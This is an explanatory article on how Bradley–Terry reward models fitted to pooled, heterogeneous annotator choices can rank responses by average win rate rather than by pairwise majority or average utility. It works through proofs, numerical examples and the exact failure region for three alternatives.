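# Condorcet inconsistency in reward models: when a fitted utility ranks alternatives differently from majority preferences

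## One utility function fitted to many people's choices

A reward model is a function that gives every response a language model might produce a single numerical score. Developers build one by collecting many people's choices between pairs of responses and finding the scores that best explain all those choices together. These scores can rank responses differently from how most of those people would. For example, suppose people on average value response a most, b next and c least, and most people also choose a over b, a over c, and b over c. The standard fit can still put b first, even with unlimited data. This happens because it uses one utility function to describe people whose utilities differ. It can't be explained by a majority outvoting a minority with more at stake, because the majority and average rankings are the same here.

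### Utilities and noisy choices

An alternative is one of the things being compared, such as a response to a prompt. An annotator is a person who reports which of two alternatives they prefer. Each annotator i has a utility u_i(x) for each alternative x, a number that is higher the more they value x. The average utility of x is the mean of u_i(x) over the population. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, take this average as what a reward model should recover. They appeal to economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. By this theorem, social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both rank risky prospects coherently, and society treats people alike and is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. They also note that their utilities concern definite outcomes rather than gambles, so the theorem supports the average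 as a target but does not strictly require it.

Annotators are noisy. Someone who slightly prefers x to y may pick y on a bad afternoon. The usual way to describe this is the Bradley–Terry model, in which x beats y with probability

σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here r(x) is the score of x, and σ is the logistic curve, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 3 gives 95%. Only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, with the scores as "playing strengths", and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. The model also has a psychological reading, in which each utility receives an independent random disturbance and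 the person chooses the option with the larger total. If the disturbances are drawn from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided, the logistic formula follows exactly.

So far this describes one person. Heterogeneity means that annotators' utilities differ, and these differences would remain even if every annotator always gave the same answer to the same question.

### From choices to scores

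To fit the model, an analyst looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If n(x, y) is the number of times x beat y, the log-likelihood of a set of scores r is

L(r) = Σ n(x, y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y)),

with the sum running over all ordered pairs. The fitted utility is the r that maximises L. Flipping the sign gives a loss to minimise, in which each recorded choice of x over y contributes log(1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))). This is ordinary logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. The counts n(x, y) carry no record of who made which choice.

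A single pair shows how the arithmetic works. Suppose annotators compare a and b 100 times and a wins 60. Write p for the probability that the model gives to a win for a. The log-likelihood is 60·log p + 40·log(1 − p), which is largest where 60/p = 40/(1 − p), that is, at p = 0.6. Since p = σ(r(a) − r(b)), the gap has to be

r(a) − r(b) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405.

Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove more generally that an alternative compared with only one other is always fitted at exactly this "perfect-fit distance" from it, whatever the rest of the data look like, as long as each has beaten the other at least once. The condition is needed because if a won all 100 comparisons, a larger gap would always raise the likelihood, and no finite gap would maximize it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference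 Learning*, deal with this in the usual way, by adding a small penalty on large scores.

The gap of 0.405 is compatible with very different populations. A hundred people might each choose a about 60% of the time, or sixty might be certain that a is better and forty certain that b is. Both populations can produce 60 choices for a and 40 for b, which give the same fitted gap.

### How reward models are trained and used

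The alternatives are usually two responses to the same prompt. Interfaces for collecting choices vary. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, lists thumbs up or down, pairs with a tie option, and the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of its model Claude. Almost everyone then reduces the answers to one "chosen" and one "rejected" response, which discards any information about strength of preference. The reward model is typically a language model that outputs a single number, which developers read at the final token of the response. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes this recipe as standard, and adds that a carefully prompted language model may supply some or all of the labels in place of people. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the Bradley–Terry loss over the whole dataset.

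In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal solution for a fixed prompt, in which the new probability of a response x is proportional to its old probability times exp(k·r(x)), where k sets how strongly training favours high scores. With k = 1, the gap of 0.405 multiplies the odds of a against b by 1.5. With k = 5, it multiplies them by about 7.6. A small error in the scores can therefore become a large one in the language model's output, and if the scores rank b above a, training shifts the model towards b.

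Fitting a separate utility to each annotator would avoid pooling, but there is rarely enough data per annotator. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, cite the public ranking site LM Arena, whose January 2024 dataset held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Pooling also occurs outside language models. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a kidney-exchange project that asked online workers which of two patients should receive a kidney, then fitted one Bradley–Terry model to everybody's answers. They call it a "leap of faith" to assume that one model can capture a group.

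The assumption dates back to at least 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet treated votes as noisy estimates of a single true ranking. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) describes his model, in which every voter picks the objectively better of two alternatives with the same probability, above one half. This is reasonable for a jury trying to establish a fact, but much less so for people who want different things from a chatbot.

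### Majorities and the Condorcet conditions

Condorcet's name is also attached to a way of ranking alternatives without any scores. The pairwise majority for two alternatives is whichever of them wins more than half of the comparisons between the two. A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other by a pairwise majority. (Some authors let ties count as well.)

There may not be one. Suppose three voters rank three alternatives as follows:

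- the first puts a over b over c;
- the second puts b over c over a;
- the third puts c over a over b.

Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. These majorities form a cycle even though each voter's preferences are coherent. No Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce them, because that would require r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a). The fitted model instead gives a, b and c the same score. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) uses the same three voters to warn economists against analysing pooled choices as if one representative person had made them.

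A utility function has too few free parameters to match every set of pairwise win rates, and cycles are the extreme case of this. Fang and colleagues count n(n − 1)/2 pairwise win rates for n alternatives, but only n − 1 free score gaps. Three alternatives have three win rates and two gaps, while a hundred have 4,950 win rates and 99 gaps.

Two requirements on a ranking method follow from these ideas. Condorcet consistency requires the method to rank a Condorcet winner first when one exists. Pairwise majority consistency requires that when the pairwise majorities form a complete ranking, the method returns that ranking. Noothigattu and colleagues present the second as a minimal requirement for any method that is claimed to respect majorities, because it applies only when the majorities are coherent. The two requirements overlap but differ. If the majorities give the ranking a, b, c, a method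 that returns a, c, b meets Condorcet consistency but fails pairwise majority consistency, and a fit that puts b first fails both. If a beats every other alternative while b, c and d form a cycle, only Condorcet consistency applies.

### Three rankings

The same population can therefore give rise to three rankings, and much of the confusion on this subject comes from sliding between them.

| Ranking | What determines it | When it exists |
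|---|---|---|
| By average utility | The mean of annotators' utilities for each alternative | Always, though single choices do not reveal it directly |
| By pairwise majority | Which alternative in each pair wins more than half the comparisons | Only when the majorities contain no cycle or tie |
| By fitted utility | The scores that maximise the likelihood of the pooled choices | Always, given a small penalty on large scores |

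If all annotators share one utility function and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the rankings by fitted utility, majority preference and total utility coincide. An alternative with higher utility wins more than half its comparisons against one with lower utility, and the fit recovers the shared utilities as data accumulate. When annotators' utilities differ, no two of these rankings are guaranteed to agree, although some special populations keep part of the guarantee. *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings* (2026) shows that when each voter either approves or disapproves of each alternative, the alternative with the highest total utility is always a Condorcet winner, counting ties as wins. This may no longer hold when some voters care more than others.

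### Two meanings of "inconsistent"

Papers on this problem also use "inconsistent" in a statistical sense unrelated to Condorcet inconsistency. An estimator is statistically consistent if it converges to its target as the data grow without limit. Aouad and colleagues call the standard maximum-likelihood fit inconsistent because, with heterogeneous annotators, it can converge to something other than its target, the average utility. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that with just two annotators and two alternatives, any algorithm given only pooled choices, not only maximum likelihood, can miss the mean utilities by an arbitrarily large amount, even when the data match the population's win rates exactly.

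Voting theorists mean something else. For them a rule is Condorcet inconsistent if it sometimes fails to put a Condorcet winner first, and the test involves no utilities at all, only the majorities. (They also use "consistency" for a third property, about merging two sets of votes, which Noothigattu and colleagues call separability.)

Either failure can occur without the other. With only two alternatives, the fit always ranks the majority's choice first, as the 60% example shows, so it meets the Condorcet requirement. It can still misestimate the average utility gap, and even get its sign wrong, because, as Aiyer and Shao point out, an alternative's average chance of winning can be above one half while its average utility gap is negative. Conversely, an estimator that recovered average utility perfectly would violate the Condorcet requirement whenever the Condorcet winner does not have the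 highest average utility. The three-response puzzle is unusual because the fit fails both tests.

### Why pooling breaks the model

Suppose every annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, each with their own utilities u_i. The pooled share of comparisons in which x beats y is then the average of σ(u_i(x) − u_i(y)) over annotators. Fitting one utility function r approximates this share with σ(r(x) − r(y)). The model is misspecified because an average of logistic functions generally differs from the logistic function of the average. There may be no r that matches the shares for every pair, and an r that does match them may not be the average utility.

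In one example population, half the annotators value a at 4 and both b and c at 0, while the other half value a and b at 4 and c at 0. The average utilities of a, b and c are 4, 2 and 0. When the pair is a and b, the first half choose a 98.2% of the time and the second half choose it 50% of the time, so a wins 74.1% overall. A single Bradley–Terry gap of 1.05 produces that rate, but the average gap is 2, which would give 88.1%. The two gaps differ because the curve flattens as the gap grows. Annotators whose gap is 4 choose a only 10 percentage points more often than 88.1%, while those whose gap is 0 choose it 38 points less often.

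If the chance of choosing one alternative over another rose linearly with the gap between their utilities, this inconsistency would not arise, because the average chance would depend only on the average gap. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) trace the problem to the relationship being nonlinear. They describe the fitted utility as that of a "mythical user", a single person invented to account for everyone's choices.

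With only a and b, a single utility function can match people's choices exactly. Scores 1.05 apart reproduce the 74.1%, so checking how well the reward model predicts choices would not reveal that the gap is about half what it should be. Once c is added, no single utility function can match all three rates. By symmetry, b beats c 74.1% of the time, which also requires a gap of 1.05. But everyone has a gap of 4 between a and c, so a beats c 98.2% of the time. Matching that rate requires a gap of 4, while the two gaps of 1.05 add up to only 2.10.

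*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the exact condition for avoiding such a clash. Each alternative must have a positive strength such that the odds of x beating y equal the strength of x divided by the strength of y. The odds of a over c must then equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. In this population the product is about 8.2, but the actual odds are about 54.6. Pooled data from a mixed population may satisfy the condition, but it doesn't have to.

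Pukdee and colleagues show that when the condition fails, the fit minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted win rates, a standard measure of how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another. Each pair is weighted by how often annotators compare it. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit here has a gap of about 1.32 between neighbouring scores. The model then predicts a 79% win rate for neighbouring alternatives, where the true rate is 74%, and 93% for a over c, where the true rate is 98%. The fit preserves the order a, b, c, but the loss depends only on the win rates and pair frequencies, with no separate term for which alternative the majority prefers. When annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted order follows average win rates rather than pairwise majorities.

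## Why the fitted ranking follows average win rates

The average win rate of an alternative is the probability that it beats an opponent drawn at random. In the population just described, a beats b 74% of the time and c 98% of the time, so its average win rate is 86%. The average win rates of b and c are 50% and 14%. The average win rate is also called the Borda score, after a voting rule proposed by Jean-Charles de Borda. Each voter gives an alternative one point for every other alternative they rank below it, and the alternative with the most points wins. If annotators always choose what they prefer and compare all pairs equally often, average win rates are proportional to these points.

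Halpern and colleagues give a general form of the central result. Suppose the data are unlimited, every alternative has its own freely adjustable score, and all alternatives face opponents from the same distribution. Then x has a higher fitted utility than y exactly when x has a higher average win rate.

### The proof

Let D be the distribution from which the data collector draws alternatives, two at a time and independently. Let P(x, z) be the share of comparisons between x and z that x wins, over the whole population of annotators. If the same alternative comes up twice, count it as a tie, so P(x, x) = 1/2. The average win rate of x is

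B(x) = E[P(x, z)], with z drawn from D.

The win rates can come from any population. They may even form a majority cycle.

The first step is to see what happens to the log-likelihood when r(x) rises slightly and every other score stays fixed. Take one opponent z, and write σ for σ(r(x) − r(z)), the model's predicted chance that x wins. Each win for x contributes log σ, which rises at the rate 1 − σ. Each loss contributes log(1 − σ), which falls at the rate σ. Since x wins a share P(x, z) of these comparisons, the average rate of change is

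P(x, z)·(1 − σ) − (1 − P(x, z))·σ = P(x, z) − σ.

The products cancel, leaving the observed win rate minus the predicted one.

The second step is to average over opponents. At the best fit, no small change in r(x) can raise the likelihood, so these differences must average to zero:

E[σ(r(x) − r(z))] = E[P(x, z)] = B(x).

Each alternative's predicted average win rate therefore equals its observed average win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the loss is convex, so scores that satisfy this equation for every alternative minimise the loss. In the earlier example, the predicted win rates for a (79% and 93%) and its true win rates (74% and 98%) both average 86%.

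The last step uses the function

f(t) = E[σ(t − r(z))],

which is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for an alternative with score t. It rises strictly with t, because σ does. The second step established that B(x) = f(r(x)) for every alternative, with the same f each time. A higher average win rate therefore always goes with a higher score, and equal average win rates go with equal scores.

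This argument assumes that the best-fitting scores are finite. They are finite exactly when the alternatives cannot be split into two groups so that one group won every comparison between them. Lester Ford found this condition in 1957, and Butler and Whelan (2000) cite it in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. A small penalty on large scores removes the need for the condition. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when annotators compare all pairs equally often, the ranking result still holds with a penalty proportional to the sum of squared scores. The penalty adds a multiple of t to f(t), and the sum still rises with t. The order is therefore the same, although predicted and observed averages no longer match exactly.

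### From chess tournaments to reward models

The result dates to Zermelo's 1929 paper, translated in 2001 as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*. The paper begins with chess tournaments in which every player meets every other equally often and the number of games won decides the ranking. Zermelo was mainly interested in tournaments without such a balanced schedule, where counting wins is unfair to players who faced strong opponents. Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* describes Zermelo's proof that, on a balanced schedule, the fitted strengths put players in the same order as their total scores. This agreement is reassuring for chess, because counting wins is fair when the schedule is balanced.

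Bradley and Terry used much the same algorithm in their 1952 paper, and Ford proved the ranking result again in 1957. According to Glickman, none of them cited Zermelo. Halpern and colleagues note that these early versions all assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the win rates. The closest precedent they find for the modern statement is a 2009 paper by Anderson, Dandurova, Falk and Yeganova. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the result for reward learning, with win rates from annotators who have different utilities. The proof still holds there because it doesn't rely on the assumption that the model is true.

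What does change is how welcome the result is, because with heterogeneous annotators total wins and pairwise majorities can give different rankings.

### What total wins leave out

The likelihood itself makes clear how little of the data the fit uses. Because log σ(r(x) − r(y)) equals r(x) − log(e^r(x) + e^r(y)), the log-likelihood of a dataset is

L(r) = Σ W(x)·r(x) − Σ m(x, y)·log(e^r(x) + e^r(y)).

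The first sum runs over alternatives and the second over pairs. W(x) is the number of comparisons that x won, and m(x, y) is the number of times annotators compared x with y. The annotators' choices appear only in the totals W(x). Two datasets with the same totals and the same number of comparisons for each pair therefore give the same fitted utility, even if the results for individual pairs are quite different.

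*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) describes how to construct datasets with different pairwise results but the same win totals. If a dataset contains a win for a over b, one for b over c and one for c over a, all three can be reversed. Each alternative then loses one win and gains another, so its total doesn't change.

Suppose, for example, that annotators compare each pair 100 times and that a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, each by 55 to 45. The majorities give the ranking a, b, c. Now reverse ten of these loops:

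| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 55–45 | 45–55 |
| b against c | 55–45 | 45–55 |
| a against c | 55–45 | 65–35 |
| Total wins for a, b, c | 110, 100, 90 | 110, 100, 90 |
| Pairwise majorities | Ranking a, b, c | Cycle: a over c, c over b, b over a |

The fit gives the same scores in both cases and ranks *a* first, so we cannot tell from the scores whether the majorities formed a ranking or a cycle.

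The standard algorithm for computing the fit uses the same limited information. Write s(x) for e^r(x). At each round the algorithm replaces s(x) with

W(x) / Σ [m(x, z) / (s(x) + s(z))],

where the sum runs over the opponents of x. *On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling* (2023) traces this update to Zermelo, who proved that repeating it leads to the unique best fit when finite scores exist. W(x) is again the only record of who won.

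To see how this can override a majority, compare two alternatives x and y among n alternatives, when annotators compare all pairs equally often. The difference between their average win rates satisfies

n·(B(x) − B(y)) = [P(x, y) − P(y, x)] + Σ [P(x, z) − P(y, z)],

with the sum running over all the other alternatives z. The first bracket is the margin between x and y themselves. The sum measures how much better x does than y against everything else. If x beats y narrowly, the first bracket is small. If y also beats some z by a landslide where x barely wins, the sum can be negative and larger in size, and the fit then puts y above x. The order of x and y therefore depends partly on comparisons that did not involve both of them.

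Whether this is a defect depends on what the ranking is for. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda scores as rewarding breadth of acceptability over depth of support, so a compromise can outrank an alternative backed by a narrow majority. Someone looking for a response that few people dislike might want that. They also report the classic criticism that the Borda rule favours bland alternatives over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition. But a developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model gets the preference for compromise from the loss function, usually without having weighed these considerations.

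### How far a Condorcet winner can fall

With two alternatives, the sum in the last formula is empty and only the margin between x and y remains. The fitted ranking then always matches the majority preference, so the two can differ only when there are at least three alternatives.

With more alternatives, a Condorcet winner can lose first place in the fitted ranking, but it can never come last. It beats each opponent more than half the time, so its average win rate is above 50%. The mean of all the average win rates, weighted by how often D draws each alternative, is 50%, because every comparison produces one win and one loss. Some other alternative must therefore be below 50%, and the fit ranks the Condorcet winner above it.

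The same argument in reverse shows that a Condorcet loser, an alternative that loses to every other by a pairwise majority, can never come first in the fitted ranking. Its average win rate is below 50%, so some other alternative's must be above 50%.

It is weak protection for the best one, because a Condorcet winner can come second to last. Take ten alternatives and annotators who always answer according to a fixed ranking:

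- 51% of annotators rank a first, and the other 49% rank it last.
- Everyone prefers each of eight ordinary alternatives to a poor one, z.
- Opinion on the eight ordinary alternatives splits evenly within each pair.

Here alternative a wins 51% of its comparisons against every opponent, so it is the Condorcet winner, with an average win rate of 51%. Each ordinary alternative wins 49% of the time against a, 50% against its seven peers and 100% against z, for an average of 55.4%. The poor alternative, z, averages 5.4%. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, a ranks ninth out of ten in the fit.

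An alternative that beats every other by a large enough majority is certain to have the highest average win rate, but the majority required grows with the number of alternatives. Suppose a wins at least a share s of its comparisons with each opponent, so its average win rate is at least s. A rival can win at most 1 − s of its comparisons with a and all of its comparisons with the remaining n − 2 alternatives. Therefore a is certain to come first only if s is greater than 1 − 1/n, which is 67% for three alternatives, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred. For example, suppose that 89% of annotators rank a first and b second among ten alternatives, while the other 11% rank b first and a last. The average win rate of b is then 90.1%, against 89% for a.

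These rankings also determine which responses training favours. Halpern and colleagues show that, in the idealised form of RLHF, the alternatives with the highest average win rates grow in probability by the largest factor. In the example with ten alternatives, training would favour all eight ordinary responses over the one that beats each of them.

### Where the theorem stops

The cancellation in the first step of the proof is special to the logistic curve. The main alternative is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which assumes normally distributed noise and replaces σ with Φ, the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. With d = r(x) − r(z) and φ for the normal density, the rate of change for one opponent becomes

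[P(x, z) − Φ(d)] · φ(d) / [Φ(d)(1 − Φ(d))].

With the normal curve, each difference between observed and predicted win rates is multiplied by a weight, which is about 1.60 when the two scores are equal and 2.43 when they are 2 apart. With the logistic curve, this weight is 1 for every pair. Under the normal curve, a mismatch in a pair whose scores are 2 apart therefore counts about one and a half times as much as the same mismatch in an even pair, so total wins no longer determine the ranking.

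Suppose a beats b 55% of the time and c 80% of the time, while b beats c 90% of the time. With equal sampling, a and b have the same average win rate, 67.5%, so the logistic fit gives them the same score. The normal fit puts b above a because b does better against c, and this fit gives more weight to mismatches in lopsided comparisons. Switching to normal noise therefore doesn't restore agreement with majorities, and in this case it moves a, the Condorcet winner, from a tie with b to below b.

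Glickman reports that Peter Bühlmann and Peter Huber proved in 1963 that, among models where the difference between two scores determines the win rate, only Bradley–Terry always ranks by total wins. The reversed loops explain why. If only totals matter, reversing a loop must leave the likelihood unchanged, and Hamilton and colleagues show that this forces the odds to multiply along a chain of alternatives, which is the Bradley–Terry condition. They add that the logistic and normal models usually give very similar fits. Average win rates are therefore a good guide to the ranking from a normal-noise fit, but the two can differ, especially where two alternatives are close.

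The proof also changes one score at a time. A neural network's weights affect many scores at once, so its training need not match every response's average win rate. Finally, the proof requires every alternative to face the same mix of opponents. If x is mostly compared with weak opponents and y with strong ones, the fit still matches each one's observed wins, but the function f differs between them, so the last step of the proof fails.

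Siththaranjan and colleagues compared the theorem with utilities learned from simulated choices. The alternatives were the numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's utility was the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, it was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability, depending on a hidden variable such as who was answering. Average utility therefore rose steadily across the range, while the average win rate dropped from about 90% to about 45% at 0.8. The learned utilities closely followed the average win rates rather than average utility.

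## How three alternatives produce a reversal

Three alternatives and 21 choices are enough for a fitted utility to contradict a coherent set of majorities. Noothigattu and colleagues give this dataset:

| Pair | Choices | Winner's share |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 3–2 | 60% |
| a against c | 3–2 | 60% |
| b against c | 10–1 | 91% |

The majorities give the ranking a, b, c, and a is the Condorcet winner. With a's score set to 0, the Bradley–Terry fit is

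r(a) = 0, r(b) ≈ 0.316, r(c) ≈ −1.256.

The fit ranks b first and a second, so it violates both Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency.

### Checking the scores

At the best fit, each alternative's predicted wins equal its actual wins. The scores predict that a beats b with probability σ(−0.316) = 0.422, that a beats c with probability σ(1.256) = 0.778, and that b beats c with probability σ(1.572) = 0.828. Multiplying by the number of comparisons in each pair gives:

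| | Predicted wins | Actual wins |
|---|---|---|
| a | 5 × 0.422 + 5 × 0.778 = 6.00 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| b | 5 × 0.578 + 11 × 0.828 = 12.00 | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| c | 5 × 0.222 + 11 × 0.172 = 3.00 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

The predicted win totals match the observed ones, and because the loss is convex, no other scores give a lower loss. The model still gets individual pairs wrong. It predicts that a wins 42% of the time against b and 78% against c, when a actually won 60% against each. These errors are equal and opposite, so they cancel in a's total.

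The conflict arises because a has the same win rate against b and c, which differ greatly in strength. Taken alone, a 60% win rate corresponds to a score gap of 0.405, as before, so a could be 0.405 above both b and c only if those two had the same score. But b wins ten in eleven comparisons with c, which corresponds to a gap of ln(10) ≈ 2.303. The best compromise puts b and c 1.572 apart, with a between them, too low relative to b and too high relative to c.

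The ranking a, b, c contradicts five of the 21 choices and b, a, c contradicts six, so counting contradictions would favor a, b, c. But the likelihood also depends on how much probability the model assigns to each choice, and it is slightly higher for b, a, c. Among scores that put a at least as high as b, the best fit ties a and b at about 1.47 above c. The data are only about 9% more probable under the reversed scores than under that tie.

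With so few choices, the evidence for b over a is slight even under the model's assumptions. More data at the same percentages would strengthen it. If every count were 100 times larger, the fitted scores would not change, but the data would be about 7,000 times more probable under them than under scores that tie a and b.

### How b overtakes a

The reversal appears gradually as b beats c more often. In the next table, the number of times b beat c changes, while c's single win over b and all of a's results stay fixed.

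| b's wins over c | r(b) | r(c) | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.41 | −0.41 | a, then b and c tied |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.60 | a, b, c |
| 4 | 0 | −0.85 | a and b tied, then c |
| 7 | 0.19 | −1.09 | b, a, c |
| 10 | 0.32 | −1.26 | b, a, c |

In every row, *a* has beaten *b* three times out of five, but *b* moves past *a* because of a series of comparisons that don't involve *a*.

Noothigattu and colleagues' monotonicity theorem states that extra wins for b over c never lower b relative to any other alternative, and never raise c relative to any other. They regard this as their main result, because a method without the property could lower b in response to evidence in its favour. The property also contributes to the reversal. Since a's lead over b is narrow, enough wins over c move b above a.

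The tie comes at exactly four wins, when annotators have compared every pair five times and a and b have each won six of their ten comparisons. The fit ranks alternatives by average win rate when all pairs have equal counts, so a and b must have the same score.

Five voters with ordinary rankings can produce this tie. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024) uses such a group to introduce the Condorcet winner. In the notation used here, two voters rank a > b > c, and the other three rank b > a > c, b > c > a, and c > a > b. Majorities prefer a to b by 3–2, a to c by 3–2, and b to c by 4–1. This makes a the Condorcet winner, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes gives a and b the same utility.

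### The reversal with equal counts

Annotators in the original example compared b with c eleven times but each of the other pairs only five times. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the 2020 results depend strongly on this difference. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) also wrote in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that the counterexample "relies on varying the number of comparisons" across pairs. If they were right, a developer could avoid the problem by collecting the same number of comparisons for every pair.

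Equal counts don't remove it. Suppose annotators compare each pair 55 times and the percentages stay the same:

| | Result | Winner's share |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 33–22 | 60% |
| a against c | 33–22 | 60% |
| b against c | 50–5 | 91% |

Adding each alternative's win rates against its two opponents gives 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 for a, 0.40 + 0.91 = 1.31 for b, and 0.40 + 0.09 = 0.49 for c. The total is highest for b, so the fit still ranks b first. The scores are now 0 for a, about 0.16 for b and about −1.04 for c. The extra comparisons between b and c in the original example roughly double b's lead over a, but b leads even without them.

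Xiao and colleagues and Ge and colleagues both report that the unrestricted fit follows the Borda rule, and that this rule can contradict pairwise majorities. Ge and colleagues' new result is a proof that reward functions restricted to a linear form can fail with equal counts.

### Five people choose a colour

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give a simpler case with equal counts and no noise. Five people rank three colours:

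- Three prefer blue to red and red to green.
- Two prefer red to green and green to blue.

Blue beats red 3–2 and beats green 3–2, while red beats green 5–0. Red has 7 pairwise wins, blue has 6 and green has 2, which are also their Borda scores. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore ranks red first, about 0.31 above blue, and green last, about 1.24 below blue.

With blue as a, red as b and green as c, this is almost the original example, with 5–0 in place of 10–1. The outcome is harder to defend because three of the five people rank blue first. Being most people's first choice is a stronger condition than being a Condorcet winner, which may be almost nobody's first choice. The fit therefore also fails majority consistency, the weaker requirement that an alternative must win if more than half of the voters rank it first.

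If green were not an option, the fit would rank blue first, because blue beats red 3–2. Green changes the ranking because the two groups place it differently relative to blue. All five people prefer red to green, but only three prefer blue to green, which gives red more total wins than blue.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues checked whether this happens in a language model. They generated 2,048 choices by repeatedly drawing two colours at random and then a person from the five-person population. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to answer a prompt asking for a favourite colour. After training, the model answered red almost every time. When they repeated the process with only red and blue, the model almost never answered red.

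The experiment confirms that the reversal can persist through training with a neural reward model and reinforcement learning. But it used single-word responses and a population constructed to produce the reversal, so it does not show how often reversals happen with real annotators and longer answers.

### The exact region of failure

For three alternatives compared equally often, simple inequalities describe every case in which the fit departs from the majority ranking. Suppose the majorities give the ranking a, b, c. Let x, y and z now stand for the margins above one half, rather than for alternatives:

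- a beats b with probability 1/2 + x.
- a beats c with probability 1/2 + y.
- b beats c with probability 1/2 + z.

All three margins are greater than 0 and at most 1/2. The sums of each alternative's win rates are

- a: 1 + x + y
- b: 1 − x + z
- c: 1 − y − z

The fit puts b above a when 1 − x + z is greater than 1 + x + y, which simplifies to

z > 2x + y.

It puts c above b when 1 − y − z is greater than 1 − x + z, which simplifies to

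x > y + 2z.

The fitted utility can never rank c above a, because c's sum is below 1 and a's is above 1. The two inequalities can't both hold, because the first implies z > x and the second implies x > z.

In the original percentages, x and y are both 0.10 and z is about 0.41, well above the threshold of 0.30. The colour example has the same x and y, with z = 0.50. The five-voter example from Lanctot and colleagues has z = 0.30, so it ends in a tie.

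The inequality x > y + 2z describes a less serious failure. Suppose a beats b 90% of the time, a beats c 55% of the time, and b beats c 55% of the time. The win rates sum to 1.45 for a, 0.65 for b and 0.90 for c, so the fit ranks them a, c, b. It reverses the majority preference between b and c because b loses so heavily to a. The Condorcet winner still comes first, so only pairwise majority consistency fails.

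These inequalities also give the size of the failure region. Suppose the three margins are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1/2. Doubling them gives three numbers X, Y and Z between 0 and 1 without changing the inequalities. For a fixed Z, the values of X and Y with 2X + Y < Z form a right triangle with sides Z/2 and Z, whose area is Z²/4. The probability that b overtakes a is therefore

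∫₀¹ Z²/4 dZ = 1/12.

The same calculation with X and Z exchanged gives 1/12 for c overtaking b. The total is 1/6, or 16.7%. Noothigattu and colleagues sampled the same space of win rates and found that Bradley–Terry produced violations in 16.6% of cases, which agrees with the exact value.

They found a slightly higher figure, 17.8%, for the Thurstone–Mosteller model. It is higher because of how the normal curve weights mismatches. When a and b are tied above c, a mismatch in either alternative's comparisons with c has more weight than one between a and b, so a smaller z is enough to move b past a. The threshold becomes y + 2wx, where w is the weight for an even pair divided by the weight for a pair with the gap between a and c, and is less than 1. The threshold for c to overtake b is lower for the same reason. Thurstone–Mosteller therefore produces a reversal for every combination of margins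 that Bradley–Terry does, and for some others.

### Why one sixth is not a rate in real data

The one-sixth share assumes that win rates are uniformly distributed and independent across pairs, which real win rates are not. Some combinations of win rates could not come from any population whose members each choose according to a utility function with Bradley–Terry noise. For example, if everyone always prefers a to b and b to c, then a cannot beat c only 55% of the time. Excluding these combinations raises the share only slightly, to 8/45, or about 18%. A different distribution over the remaining combinations could change it much more.

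Strong stochastic transitivity reduces the share to zero. It requires that if a usually beats b and b usually beats c, then a beats c at least as often as it beats b, and at least as often as b beats c. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026), a paper on learning from repeated comparisons, proves that a Condorcet winner then has the highest average win rate. This holds because no rival does better than the Condorcet winner against any shared opponent.

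With three alternatives, the condition means that y is at least as large as both x and z, which rules out both kinds of reversal. The original example clearly violates it, because b beats c 91% of the time, while a beats b but beats c only 60% of the time. But the condition is much stricter than necessary. It fails in two thirds of the artificial space, and reversals occur in only a quarter of that region.

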